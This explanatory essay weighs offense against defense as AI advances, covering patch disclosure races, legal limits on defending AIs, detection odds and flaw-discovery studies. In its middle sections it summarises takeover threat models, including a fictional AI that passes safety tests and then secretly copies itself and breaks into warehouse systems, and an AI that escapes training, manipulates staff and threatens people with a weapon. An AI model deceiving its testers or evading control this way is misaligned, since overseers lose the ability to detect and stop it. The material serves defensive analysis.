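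Google saw an increase in exploited flaws, but The Business Times found no rise up to late July in the number on the US government's list, so the increase may not be general.

One case in Google's study shows how a defender's discovery can help attackers. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in remote-access software made by BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more had started within a week. Many organizations would still have been weeks away from installing a patch.

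Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its patch, even if the maker publishes no details. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* explains that attackers routinely compare the old and new versions of a program, often within hours of the release. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that automates this comparison and then tries to build an attack. Publishing a patch therefore protects those who install it quickly but puts everyone else in more danger.

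This problem is less severe for disease, because a vaccine does not teach anyone how to make the pathogen. An attacker might still learn which part of the pathogen the vaccine targets and try to change that part, but would then have to prepare and release a new version.

### PHP2Shell

To reduce the danger from published patches, software makers usually keep a flaw secret until a patch is ready, then release the patch to everyone at once. In October 2026, this process failed badly for two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an outsider take control of a web server.

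Researchers using AI found the flaws in August. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying bug for two years but did not immediately see it as a serious danger. They also had trouble finding a fix that would not break PHP's many third-party extensions. The foundation that maintains the language has only one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

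The foundation planned to release the patches on October 22. On October 20, the flaws' official reference numbers leaked, and the foundation moved the release up to October 21. The company whose researchers had found the flaws then accidentally posted a video of the attack. On the morning of October 21, more than six hours before the official release, another company published software that contained the fix. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) reports the foundation's complaint that this let attackers analyze the fix while most users had no patch.

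At least one attacker may have known about the flaws before they were disclosed. On October 17, four days before the patch, someone tried to exploit them on a decoy server that Amazon runs to observe attackers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026). It is unclear how the attacker learned of the flaws, or whether this and the other early attempts would have worked on real servers. After the release, the internet company Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts within 45 minutes and hundreds of thousands within two hours.

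Two days after the patch, more than 34.4 million PHP installations were still vulnerable, according to a count by the company Censys cited in Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* (2026). Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* gives a much lower range of about two million to more than five million exposed hosts. About 73 percent of installations were running versions that the maintainers no longer supported, so many owners had no official patch to install.

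Some owners, including London's Metropolitan Police and the Australian cybersecurity agency, took their websites offline. The agency's website carried its advice about the flaws. Disconnecting a server is crude, but its owner can do it before a patch exists and without understanding the attack. This gains time, as slowing the spread of a disease does.

The damage was small. About three weeks after the patch, there had been millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026). Experts told ITPro that there were so few because the attack was hard to carry out on a live system. An easier attack could have led to a disaster, because millions of installations were slow to update or unsupported.

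The response to a similar flaw in WordPress, the website software, went better. WordPress released a patch on July 17, 2026, and attackers began probing within hours. But WordPress had also forced automatic updates, and Wordfence, which sells security software, wrote in *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026) that most sites were probably no longer vulnerable. Wordfence gave its paying customers extra protection the same day, while users of its free version had to wait 30 days (*wp2shell Aftermath*, 2026).

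Automatic updates largely eliminate the delay in adoption, but they make thorough testing more important. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. An AI that could update every computer on Earth in a minute could also spread a faulty update that quickly.

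### Permission to act

Updates can be automatic because computer owners allow them, in effect giving permission before anyone knows what the next threat will be. Without such permission, a defender may have a working countermeasure but no right to use it. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally forbids accessing someone else's computer without authorization, with no exception for people trying to stop an attack.

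*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) considers what this means for AI systems that defend against a hostile AI. If a defending AI follows the intentions of the people who control it, and those people have to obey the law, then the AI has to obey it too. A hostile AI can break into servers, spend stolen money and manipulate people. The essay describes five legal forms that a defending AI could take:

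| Form | What it may do | Limits outside its own systems |
|---|---|---|
| Private security company | Defend its clients' systems against clear attackers | Has few legal options beyond its clients' servers |
| Police | Use wider powers than a company | Can act only on the state's territory, and only once someone has broken the law |
| Army | Act against foreign targets under the laws of war | Usually cannot act against the state's own citizens, and may start or widen a war |
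| Security service | Act secretly at home or abroad, perhaps outside local law | May cause escalation if someone discovers the operation |
| Sovereign (an AI that runs a state or closely advises its leader) | Do whatever the state's constitution and laws allow | Needs the political leadership's control or a democratic mandate |

Whether defenders can act also depends on the dangerous AI's owner. If the AI has escaped its owner's control, the owner can give defenders permission to stop it. But an owner might want the AI to take over, or might not believe it is dangerous. In either case, otto.barten and Martin think perhaps only an official police AI could act, and only if the dangerous AI was breaking the law. The police could not stop an AI that took power entirely by legal means.

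This last problem is probably smaller for weapons of mass destruction than for a gradual political takeover. Many countries make it a crime to develop a biological weapon, or to attempt or conspire to do so, so police can step in long before anyone uses the weapon. But they need evidence of what the suspect intends, and if a method is novel, its ingredients may be legal and its preparation may look like ordinary research.

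Defenders also have advantages because they act legally. As otto.barten and Martin point out, they may have more money and staff, public credibility, and the cooperation of the authorities. They can ask an internet provider to disconnect a server or a factory to make a vaccine, and expect the request to be considered. A hostile AI would have to deceive, pay or coerce people to get the same help.

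The FBI has already removed malicious programs from other people's computers without asking the owners first. On March 2, 2021, Microsoft announced that attackers were exploiting flaws in its Exchange email software. The attackers had left hidden access programs on many servers, and some owners did not remove them. In April, a US court authorized the FBI to delete these programs from hundreds of servers in the United States. The FBI could clean many servers once it had permission, but the authorization came more than five weeks after Microsoft's announcement and did not cover servers in other countries. The FBI also did not patch the underlying flaws.

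A defender that doesn't wait for permission can cause damage. In August 2003, while the Blaster worm was spreading through Windows computers, someone released a second worm, Welchia, which removed Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks.

Governments could reduce the delay by deciding in advance who may act, on what evidence, and within what limits. A court could keep a judge on call, or a law could allow police to disconnect a machine temporarily and review the decision afterwards. otto.barten and Martin warn that looser rules could themselves pose a threat or make citizens' lives worse. A power to enter any computer immediately would also be useful to a government that wanted to spy on its opponents, and to any AI that gained control of it.

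No such law would cover an attack that comes from another state. The defending state would have to ask the other government to act, and use its own army or security service if that government refused or took too long. The other government might not know whether the AI entering its systems was there to stop a rogue or to attack, and might retaliate before it found out.

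## Covering every route when the attacker needs only one

An attacker can choose how to cause mass destruction, and defenders have to be ready for every choice. In *Attack vs. Defense in Nation-State Cyber Operations*, Schneier gives this imbalance and the complexity of modern networks as the two main reasons why attack is easier than defense on the internet. People in computer security call the imbalance the defender's dilemma, and often say that attackers only have to be right once. How much it helps attackers depends on how many routes there are and how often the defense on each one fails.

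### How protection falls as routes multiply

Suppose there are n routes of attack, and the defense on each fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that every defense holds is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance that each defense fails | All hold, 10 routes | All hold, 50 routes | All hold, 500 routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | Almost 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 61% |
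| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

If each defense fails 1 percent of the time, a defender blocks 99 percent of routes on average. But the chance of blocking every route is only 61 percent with 50 routes, and less than 1 percent with 500. With ten times as many routes, each defense has to fail about one-tenth as often to give the same protection.

The formula applies only when the attacker knows which defense has failed or can keep trying routes until one works. An attacker who gets a single attempt and picks a route at random succeeds only 1 percent of the time, whether there are 50 routes or 500. An attacker who can try 50 different routes succeeds 39 percent of the time. Computer criminals can often make thousands of attempts at almost no cost. Someone who tries to build a weapon and fails may go to prison, but if there are many hostile actors, another may then try a different route.

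Failures are also rarely independent. If 500 defenses fail only when a shared power supply does, and it fails 1 percent of the time, they all hold 99 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent if each failed independently at that rate. A power failure would open every route at once, but an attacker who needs only one gains little from the other 499.

### The weakest link

In a multipolar world, many states and companies each defend a part. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described this kind of problem with an imaginary round island called Anarchia. Each islander owns a slice of the island and builds a dike along its stretch of coast. If the sea comes over any of the dikes, it floods everybody. The island's protection is therefore the height of its lowest dike:

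protection = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ),

where each x is one islander's dike. Hirshleifer compared this with goods for which contributions add up, and with "best-shot" goods, for which only the largest contribution counts. His example of a best shot was a ring of missile batteries around a city, all firing at one incoming missile. The city survives if any battery hits it.

Suppose nine islanders would each like a dike three meters high, but the tenth can afford only one meter. The island gets one meter of protection, and the nine have no reason to build higher. Even if all ten could afford three meters, each would want to build that high only if the others did, so they might all settle for one. But no one gains by free riding, because anyone who lowers their own dike floods themselves along with everybody else. Hirshleifer concluded that people would probably underprovide weakest-link goods like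 this one less than goods for which contributions add up.

The economist Hal Varian applied the model to the reliability of computer systems in 2004. He found that adding people makes a system more reliable if it depends on their total effort, but less reliable if it depends on whoever tries least.

Devising a counter to a new attack is close to a best-shot problem. Having many capable powers helps, because one laboratory that develops a vaccine can share it with the world. Deploying the counter is closer to a weakest-link problem if the attack can spread from anywhere that lacks it, so having many powers makes deployment harder.

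In DNA screening, for example, the tools as repaired earlier caught an average of 97 percent of the redesigned proteins most likely to work. But an attacker who can choose where to order would choose the company with the worst tool, or one that does not screen at all. The lowest score is therefore the one that matters, and the average can be very misleading.

Strong defenders often do better by paying to improve the weakest defender's defenses than by improving their own. Rich countries that had already eliminated smallpox at home helped to pay for vaccination elsewhere, and the last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. This approach needs the weaker party's consent, and a state might refuse to let a rival inspect its laboratories or install software on its computers. Money also doesn't help if the weakest defender is planning the attack.

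Many dangers do not fit Hirshleifer's model exactly. A bomb that gets past one country's defenses does not destroy other countries. Even in a pandemic, a country with good hospitals and clean air would suffer less than its neighbors. The model fits best when damage spreads easily and local protection does little to stop it.

### When one domain is enough

Defenders usually respond to unreliable defenses by adding layers. For defense against hostile AI, otto.barten and Martin recommend the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each layer has holes but other layers cover them. If three independent layers each miss 10 percent of attacks, only 0.1 percent get through all three.

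Layers of defense are useful only if the attack has to pass through them. otto.barten and Martin state a "single domain theorem," under which the entire defense fails if offense can beat defense in just one domain that is sufficient for takeover. Their domains include hacking, manipulating people, long-term planning and inventing new technology.

The theorem is true almost by definition. If winning in one domain is enough, an attacker who wins there succeeds no matter how well the defenders do elsewhere. People can reasonably dispute whether any domain is sufficient. otto.barten and Martin say it is unclear how capable an AI would have to be, but they think making an extremely deadly biological weapon could plausibly be enough.

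They also give the example of an AI that escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to do it again unless people obey. This attack is short, but it isn't confined to one domain. Defenders could stop it by securing the training environment, training staff to resist manipulation, or keeping the weapon off any computer the AI could reach. The AI also needs people to give in to its threat. An attacker who only wants to kill people doesn't need their obedience, so a single domain is more likely to be enough for destruction than for takeover.

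otto.barten and Martin rate the current balance in several domains, though they call the ratings speculative. They consider biology strongly favorable to offense and computer security moderately so. They are unsure about large-scale persuasion, and think that physical defense depends on the circumstances. Biology is also probably the likeliest of these to be sufficient for mass death. A cyberattack can shut down power stations and hospitals, but people can usually repair them, while a persuasive AI still needs someone to do something destructive.

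If these ratings are roughly right, defenders should not divide their effort evenly. Excellent computer security cannot make up for a gap in biological defense if a pathogen alone can cause a catastrophe. But closing every domain that is sufficient by itself would not guarantee safety, because attackers can combine domains. An outbreak that a country could normally survive might become a catastrophe if a cyberattack had disabled its hospitals and disease reporting.

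otto.barten and Martin illustrate how layers of defense can work with a story about LogiCore-7, a fictional AI that manages deliveries. It passes its safety tests, then secretly copies itself onto other computers and breaks into warehouse control systems. Separate monitoring systems detect strange network traffic and unusual use of computing power, and people isolate the AI before it can do serious harm. The defenders have time and several chances to notice the AI because its plan requires it to spread through many systems first.

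### The attacker's dilemma

Bejtlich (2009), a computer security specialist, generalized this in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*. An intruder leaves many different traces, and defenders need to detect only one of them to start responding, which Bejtlich called the intruder's dilemma. He added that the more systems an intruder enters, the more likely someone is to notice. But defenders have to be able to see the traces, and Bejtlich acknowledged that security teams often cannot arrange this because other departments own the computers.

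David Bianco, who researches intrusion detection, calls much the same idea the attacker's dilemma. In *Five Lies and a Truth*, Bianco (2021) argues that the defender's dilemma comes from looking only at the moment of entry. After getting in, an intruder still has to explore the network, maintain access, and reach the target. Bianco therefore rejects the claim that nobody can defend against zero-days, because an intruder who exploits a new flaw often behaves in familiar ways afterward.

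Something similar may be true of novel weapons. An attacker might build a weapon on a principle that no defender understands and still have to buy equipment, move money, recruit people or use a large amount of computing power. Defenders know how to look for these activities, though harmless projects often involve them too.

If an attack has k steps and defenders have an independent chance d of detecting each one, the attack stays hidden throughout with probability

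(1 − d)ᵏ.

An attack with 20 steps and a 10 percent chance of detection at each stays hidden 12 percent of the time. If the chance at each step is 1 percent, the attack stays hidden 82 percent of the time, and it would need about 69 steps to give defenders an even chance of noticing it. Bianco's argument is therefore persuasive only if defenders are reasonably good at detecting individual steps.

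Defenders also have to detect an attack early enough to stop it. In the 10 percent example, they have an 88 percent chance of detecting it at some point. If they can stop it only by detecting it within the first ten steps, their chance of detecting it in time is 65 percent.

AI agents make defense harder. In *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics*, an article for Splunk, which sells security-monitoring software, Bianco says that agents can complete in minutes an attack that used to take days or weeks, and can work on hundreds of machines at once. He thinks they may leave more traces than a careful human would, but defenders have much less time to act on them. Attackers can also tolerate failure, because an AI that fails 95 percent of the time is still useful if attempts cost almost nothing.

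Bianco expects AI attackers to fall for decoys more easily than people do. A decoy might be a fake server, or a fake password left for an intruder to find. Legitimate users have no reason to touch either, so an alarm from a decoy is much more likely to be real than one triggered by unusual activity. Decoys could partly solve the problem of false alarms, but Bianco is predicting how agents will behave, and a more capable AI might learn to recognize decoys.

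In *Why Assume AI Breach is the Next Evolution in Security*, Bianco concludes that the attacker's dilemma will help only defenders who can act at machine speed. He wants software to investigate alarms and carry out responses that people have approved in advance. Splunk has a commercial interest in that advice, but the slow response to the break-in at Hugging Face supports it.

### When each argument applies

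Both dilemmas can hold at once, because one is about the steps within an attack and the other is about the number of attacks. Suppose ten actors each attempt a 20-step attack, and defenders have a 10 percent chance of noticing each step and stop 90 percent of the attacks they notice. The defenders then have a 79 percent chance of stopping each attack, so each attacker has poor odds, but they have only about a 10 percent chance of stopping all ten. Noticing every attack would raise that chance only to 35 percent, because their response would still fail one time in ten. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping all ten, they would need to stop each one about 99 percent of the time.

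The attacker's dilemma is much weaker when an attack has few steps. Breaking into a large company may take dozens, but releasing a pathogen that someone already has may take only two or three. AI could also shorten the preparation. A person who needs five experts has to approach people who might go to the police, but would avoid that risk if an AI could do the experts' work.

The 12 percent figure also assumes that detection at each step is independent. If there is a one in five chance that none of the defenders' sensors can pick up a novel method, the attack stays hidden at least 20 percent of the time, however many steps it has. Correlation helps the side that has to succeed every time, so it can help defenders who must keep 500 routes closed, and it helps an attacker who must get through 20 steps unnoticed.

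Bejtlich's point about size applies best to attacks that need a lot of preparation, such as planting thousands of hidden devices. It applies less to something that spreads by itself, such as a pathogen, which may need only one small laboratory. By the time an outbreak is big enough to be obvious, defenders have lost much of their time to respond.

Much also depends on whether people can recover from a successful attack. Bianco argues that exposure is permanent, because once defenders identify an attacker's tools and techniques, they can share that knowledge and use it to block the same methods everywhere. Companies can therefore lose to a new technique once and be much safer afterwards. This is a good reason for optimism about ordinary cybercrime, but it doesn't apply to a weapon that destroys civilization the first time someone uses it.

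Finally, one alarm is enough only if it leads to an adequate response. On June 27, OpenAI's staff knew about the suspicious scanning in their network but did not recognize it as dangerous. In the formula, d should therefore be the chance that somebody notices a step, understands it and can act on it. This may be much smaller than the chance that a sensor records something.

### Do software flaws run out?

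The defender's dilemma would matter much less if there were few enough routes for defenders to close them all. otto.barten and Martin think the routes to an AI takeover are fairly consistent and can be defined. Seth Herd, commenting on their essay, thought that defenses like the ones they propose would gain only months to years, because a superintelligence could invent new methods. There is some evidence from software on the narrower question of whether people who keep looking for flaws eventually find most of them.

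In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 zero-day exploits, which are working attacks on flaws that have no patch. The exploits came from a private group of researchers and covered 2002 to 2016. They lasted 6.9 years on average after discovery. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. After finding a usable flaw, the group took a median of 22 days to develop a working exploit.

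Ablon and Bogart, who did the study for the RAND Corporation, also estimated how often outsiders found and disclosed the same flaws. Outsiders found about 5.7 percent of the group's stockpile in a typical year, under 1 percent over 90 days, and 40 percent over the full 14 years. An attacker with a secret stockpile could therefore expect most of it to remain useful for years, even while defenders were finding and fixing many other flaws.

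Flaws may be so plentiful that two people rarely find the same one, or so hard to find that few people find them at all, and both could be true. If flaws are plentiful, fixing one does little good because the attacker can use another, but if they are hard to find, fixing one may deprive the attacker of something difficult to replace.

Biologists estimate fish populations by catching some fish, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method can estimate the number of flaws in a program. Suppose defenders find 100 flaws, attackers find 50, and five are the same. The defenders have found a tenth of the attackers' flaws, which suggests that they have found about a tenth of all flaws, or 100 out of about 1,000. The true number is lower if the two sides look in different places, and higher if both find mainly the easy flaws.

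Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found more overlap in *Taking Stock*, a study of more than 2,600 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Overall, two or more parties had independently found 12.7 percent of the flaws. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14 percent for Firefox, and 21.9 percent for Android.

Some press reports, such as The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*, give 15 to 20 percent, from an earlier version of the study. The researchers lowered the estimates for Chrome and Firefox after a manual check. Many of the Chrome duplicates had come from Google's automatic testing software or from one person who reported the same flaw repeatedly.

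The two studies measured different things, which probably explains part of the gap. Ablon and Bogart compared a secret stockpile with public discoveries, and suggest that people who build exploits privately may look for different flaws and use different techniques. Herr and colleagues counted flaws reported to software makers, so many of the finders may have been looking for similar things. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. A secret attacker is probably more like the private exploit builders, so the lower figure seems the better guide.

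Both studies predate AI tools that could search large programs well. If attackers and defenders now use similar models, they may find the same flaws more often, which would make each fix more likely to remove one of the attacker's options. There does not seem to be a comparable estimate for AI-assisted searches.

### Repeated AI searches of curl

curl is a good place to look for signs that flaws are running out. It is a program and software library for transferring data, and Apple's and Microsoft's operating systems include it. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, publishes unusually detailed accounts of its security problems.

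Several AI tools had already examined curl's 178,000 lines of code by spring 2026, and their findings had led to 200 to 300 fixes, according to a summary on daily.dev. On May 6, according to Stenberg (2026) in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, the project received a report from Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model used in Project Glasswing. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but after several hours of checking, Stenberg and his colleagues accepted only one, which they rated low in severity. Of the other four, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug.

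The supply of vulnerabilities does not seem to be running low, although in May it would have been reasonable to guess that it was. Stenberg (2026) has since announced, in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, that the release due on October 14 would fix 22 vulnerabilities, compared with ten in the previous release. The project brought the release forward by a few weeks because of one of them, which was only the third since 2021 that it had rated high in severity.

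In another post, Stenberg (2026) reported that the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities so far that year. The project had counted 215 security fixes in its entire history up to the previous release, so 2026 accounts for roughly a third of the vulnerabilities ever found in a program that is almost 30 years old.

These numbers do not prove that curl has an endless supply of flaws. More people were looking, with better tools, and the maintainers had accepted no vulnerability reports in July so they could rest. Stenberg expected a backlog when they resumed. But he was also on the security teams of other projects that had not paused, and he had not seen the flood of reports there slow down.

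Programmers also keep adding flaws. curl's previous release contained 525 sets of changes, made over 70 days. Suppose programmers add 20 flaws a year to a program, and an annual search finds half of those present. In the long run, about 20 remain after each search, or about two if the search finds 90 percent. Better searches can make flaws much rarer, but they can't remove the last few while the code keeps changing.

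To tell whether flaws are running out, people would have to search the same code repeatedly with equal effort and see whether they found fewer each time. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes something close to this, an Anthropic service that scans important open-source projects at intervals and that curl joined in the autumn of 2026. A fall in findings would still be hard to interpret, because Stenberg does not think Anthropic has said exactly which model it uses or how often it repeats a scan.

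Defenders can sometimes close many routes at once. Stenberg estimates that 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities would probably not have existed if the project had written curl in a language that prevents certain memory errors. Nobody would have had to find those flaws individually, though the other 67 would have remained.

### Why biology and physics may be different

Even if maintainers eventually find nearly all the flaws in curl, we could not infer much about defending against pathogens. Maintainers can read all of a program's code, test it millions of times without hurting anyone, and change whatever they like. Nobody can rewrite the human immune system that way. Researchers also cannot safely test every suspected weakness, and if they create a dangerous pathogen to study it, they may give attackers a weapon before anyone has a counter.

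There are also far too many possible pathogens to check one by one. Even a short protein of 100 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, but almost none of these would be harmful, so that figure greatly overstates the number of routes open to an attacker. A pathogen also has to reach people through the air, food, water, insects or contact, and blocking one of these can stop many different pathogens. Defenders may therefore have a better chance of covering these few means of transmission than of preparing for each possible pathogen.

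Nobody can make even this rough count for unknown physics. Comparing two catches works only after people have found some flaws and seen how often their discoveries overlap, and no such sample exists for undiscovered ways to destroy a civilization. The laws of physics do have an advantage over software, because they don't acquire new flaws through updates. But a route that has always existed can remain unknown until someone discovers it, as nuclear fission did until the end of 1938, and people may then have no way to close it.

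## Whether superhuman defenders narrow or widen the gap

In a world of many superintelligences, the attacker and the defenders would both think far faster and better than people do. These improvements probably wouldn't cancel out, because intelligence speeds up thinking much more than physical work, and attack and defense require the two in different proportions.

In the earlier example, a 100-day attack was visible for 40 days, but defenders needed 15 days to recognize it and 30 to counter it, or 45 in total. Suppose recognizing the attack takes three days of collecting samples and 12 of analysis, and the countermeasure takes ten days to design and 20 to manufacture and deliver. If AI makes analysis and design ten times faster, the defenders need about 25 days (3 + 1.2 + 1 + 20) and finish about 15 days before the attack ends.

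This assumes the visible part still lasts 40 days. A more capable attacker might prepare something that spreads twice as fast, which would leave only 20 days and make the defenders five days late again. Thinking even faster would not save them, because 23 of their 25 days are physical work. They would need factories, stockpiles or sensors built before the attack.

Each of the quantities in the race changes in its own way:

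- **Hidden preparation** probably takes up more of the attack. A superhuman attacker needs fewer accomplices, makes fewer mistakes, and can choose the method that leaves its first trace latest. AI also lets defenders examine far more records, but only records that somebody keeps.
- **Detection latency** could fall a lot. Hugging Face's language models did days of log analysis in hours, and a superhuman analyst might also work out what an unfamiliar trace means. But the attacker could create misleading traces to waste the analyst's time.
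- **Counter time** falls only as far as testing, production and adoption allow, as the COVID-19 vaccine showed.
- **Coverage** could go either way, because the same intelligence that finds and closes routes for defenders finds new ones for attackers.

### When more effort helps the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) studies what happens to coverage when attackers and defenders both invest more. The analysis applies to AI because a tool that finds software flaws twice as fast has much the same effect as doubling the number of people looking for them.

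In their software model, a program has N flaws. The attacker makes enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D, each at random. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not found it too, so the expected number of usable flaws, or zero-days, is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The "min" terms mean that neither side can find more flaws than there are. Suppose there are ten. If each side finds one, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker will have 0.9 zero-days on average. If each finds five, the average is 2.5, and if each finds all ten, the attacker has none.

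Their model of an invasion has the same shape for a different reason. A border has ten points where an attacker might strike, and the defender does not know which it will choose. In the model, one unit of troops is the most that can usefully fight at one point, and each defending soldier uses up two attackers. The defender does best to spread its troops evenly, and the attacker does best to concentrate them. With two units on each side, the defender has 0.2 at each point. The attacker sends a full unit to each of two points, loses 0.4 at each, and gets 1.2 units through. With five units on each side, the defender has 0.5 at each point, which is enough to use up a full attacking unit, so no attackers get through.

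| Investment by each side | Attacking force that breaks through | Zero-days the attacker expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

In both models, extra investment helps attackers at first because they can exploit gaps, but later helps defenders because no gaps are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. It suggests that superhuman AI might eventually make software very safe after a dangerous period.

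In the software model, the attacker's stock of zero-days starts to shrink once each side has found half of the flaws, but the defender is not yet safe at that point. If a large system has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 99 percent of them, the attacker can still expect to have about ten zero-days, and may need only one.

The software model also assumes that the program gains no new flaws and that each side finds flaws independently of the other. If automated tools tend to find the same flaws, defenders do better than the table suggests. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. They think automation clearly favors defenders in the long run if defenders' tools can find a large majority of the flaws, and find them faster than programmers add new ones.

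The number of routes may not stay fixed either. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies ran a deception campaign that led the German army to spread its forces over many plausible landing sites. In the invasion model, five units stop an equal attacker at ten points. If the attacker can make 20 points plausible, the same defenders have only 0.25 units at each, and 2.5 attacking units get through. The defenders would need ten units to be safe again. A superhuman attacker could add routes with feints or by inventing new methods that really work. If greater intelligence adds routes as fast as it helps defenders cover them, the defensive phase never begins.

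Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce the pattern:

1. A defender who fully covers a route stops nearly all attacks along it.
2. With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every route.
3. At some lower level of investment, the attacker can exploit a gap in at least one route.
4. The whole attack fails if it fails on every route, and achieves something if it succeeds on any.

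The last two clearly hold for weapons of mass destruction, but it is doubtful that the two favoring the defender do. A patch fully closes a software flaw, but there may be no comparable protection against some weapons, and nobody knows how many routes to such weapons biology or physics offers. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens for future work.

Missile defense shows what can happen when full coverage is impossible. In a simple model that they take from the military literature, the expected number of missiles that hit a ship is

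Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A),

where A is the number of missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor destroys its target, and Q the chance that a missile hits if nothing stops it. Suppose there is one interceptor per missile, P is 90 percent and Q is 100 percent. One missile out of ten gets through, or ten out of a hundred. Here, scaling up both sides equally helps the attacker without limit, because the defender can't fill the sky with interceptors that would get in each other's way.

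### Advantages that defenders could keep

A defender can read its own source code, legally test its own machines for as long as it likes, and fix the flaws it finds, while an outside attacker often has to work without the code and avoid detection. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that defenders should use this advantage to attack their own systems before anyone else does. They want offensive agents to stay inside audited test environments and pass their findings to agents that can only defend.

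Developers can also give defenders a new model before the public gets it, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. In the software model, suppose there are 1,000 flaws. If attackers and defenders have each found 100, on average 90 of the attackers' flaws are unknown to the defenders. If a head start lets defenders find 900 before the attackers find their 100, that average falls to ten. The benefit depends on fixing the flaws during the head start, and so far fixing flaws has been slower than finding them.

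Defenders may be able to avoid the search for flaws by proving mathematically that a program can never do certain things. A proof holds however clever the attacker is, as long as its assumptions are true. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, think AI may make such proofs practical for some well-equipped companies. Encryption is an encouraging precedent. In the Second World War, codebreakers read messages encrypted by the German Enigma machine. Today anyone can download encryption software that, as far as the public knows, no government can break, so spies usually steal the keys or trick the people who have them.

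If aligned systems control 99 percent of the world's computers and factories, perhaps they can do whatever an unaligned system does, on a larger scale. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this idea precise as the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains about as much influence, which they can later use for whatever they decide they want.

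The argument relies on symmetry. If the 99 percent split into 99 groups, each as large as the unaligned AI, and each group copies the AI's strategy, each should do about as well as the AI. Together they should then keep about 99 percent of the influence. In practice they could do better by uniting to stop the AI.

Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true. He treats it as a useful default and lists 11 ways it could fail. The most important to him is that people may be unable to build AI that is both capable and aligned, so that there is no aligned system to do the copying. Several others matter here:

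- Humans are fragile. An AI that doesn't depend on living things can threaten them with a plague, and they may have no equivalent threat.
- A minority can threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. The majority can't copy this, because it wants the world to survive.
- An actor that cares less about catastrophe can take risks that others won't. Christiano thought this was probably a small problem, because deliberate attempts to cause extinction seem more dangerous than accidents, but he said technology could change that.
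- An AI may invest everything in future influence while people spend most of what they have on living well. If people invest only a tenth of their 99 percent, an AI with 1 percent could end up with about a tenth of the influence.

The assumption is about competition for influence, where copying a rival's strategy is a good way to keep up. Copying is much less useful for surviving a weapon. If one group in 100 learns how to destroy everyone, the other 99 gain nothing by learning it too, except perhaps deterrence or a clue about how to counter it. A large majority helps against mass destruction mainly because it can pay for more sensors, laboratories and protection.

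### Does the balance ever change much?

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues from history that technology rarely shifts the offense-defense balance by much. Since the 1970s, the cost of computing has fallen by a factor of about ten million, yet cyberattacks do not threaten a large share of the internet economy. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable increase in biological attacks. Deaths in war as a share of the world's population have varied enormously since 1400 but show almost no long-run trend, even though weapons have gone from swords to airstrikes and nuclear bombs.

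His tentative explanation is that real attackers also have to defend themselves. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and hackers need good security of their own. A technology that helps offense may therefore help and hurt everybody about equally. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to be different has a heavy burden of proof.

The critics' best reply is that deaths in war don't measure the balance between offense and defense. Defenders had a strong advantage in the trenches of the First World War, and millions died anyway. The death toll may depend mostly on how much a country is willing to lose before it gives up. The internet data have a similar problem, because people put valuable things online only after they have reasonable ways to protect them. If encryption had failed, there would be less online commerce to attack, so the losses might still look modest.

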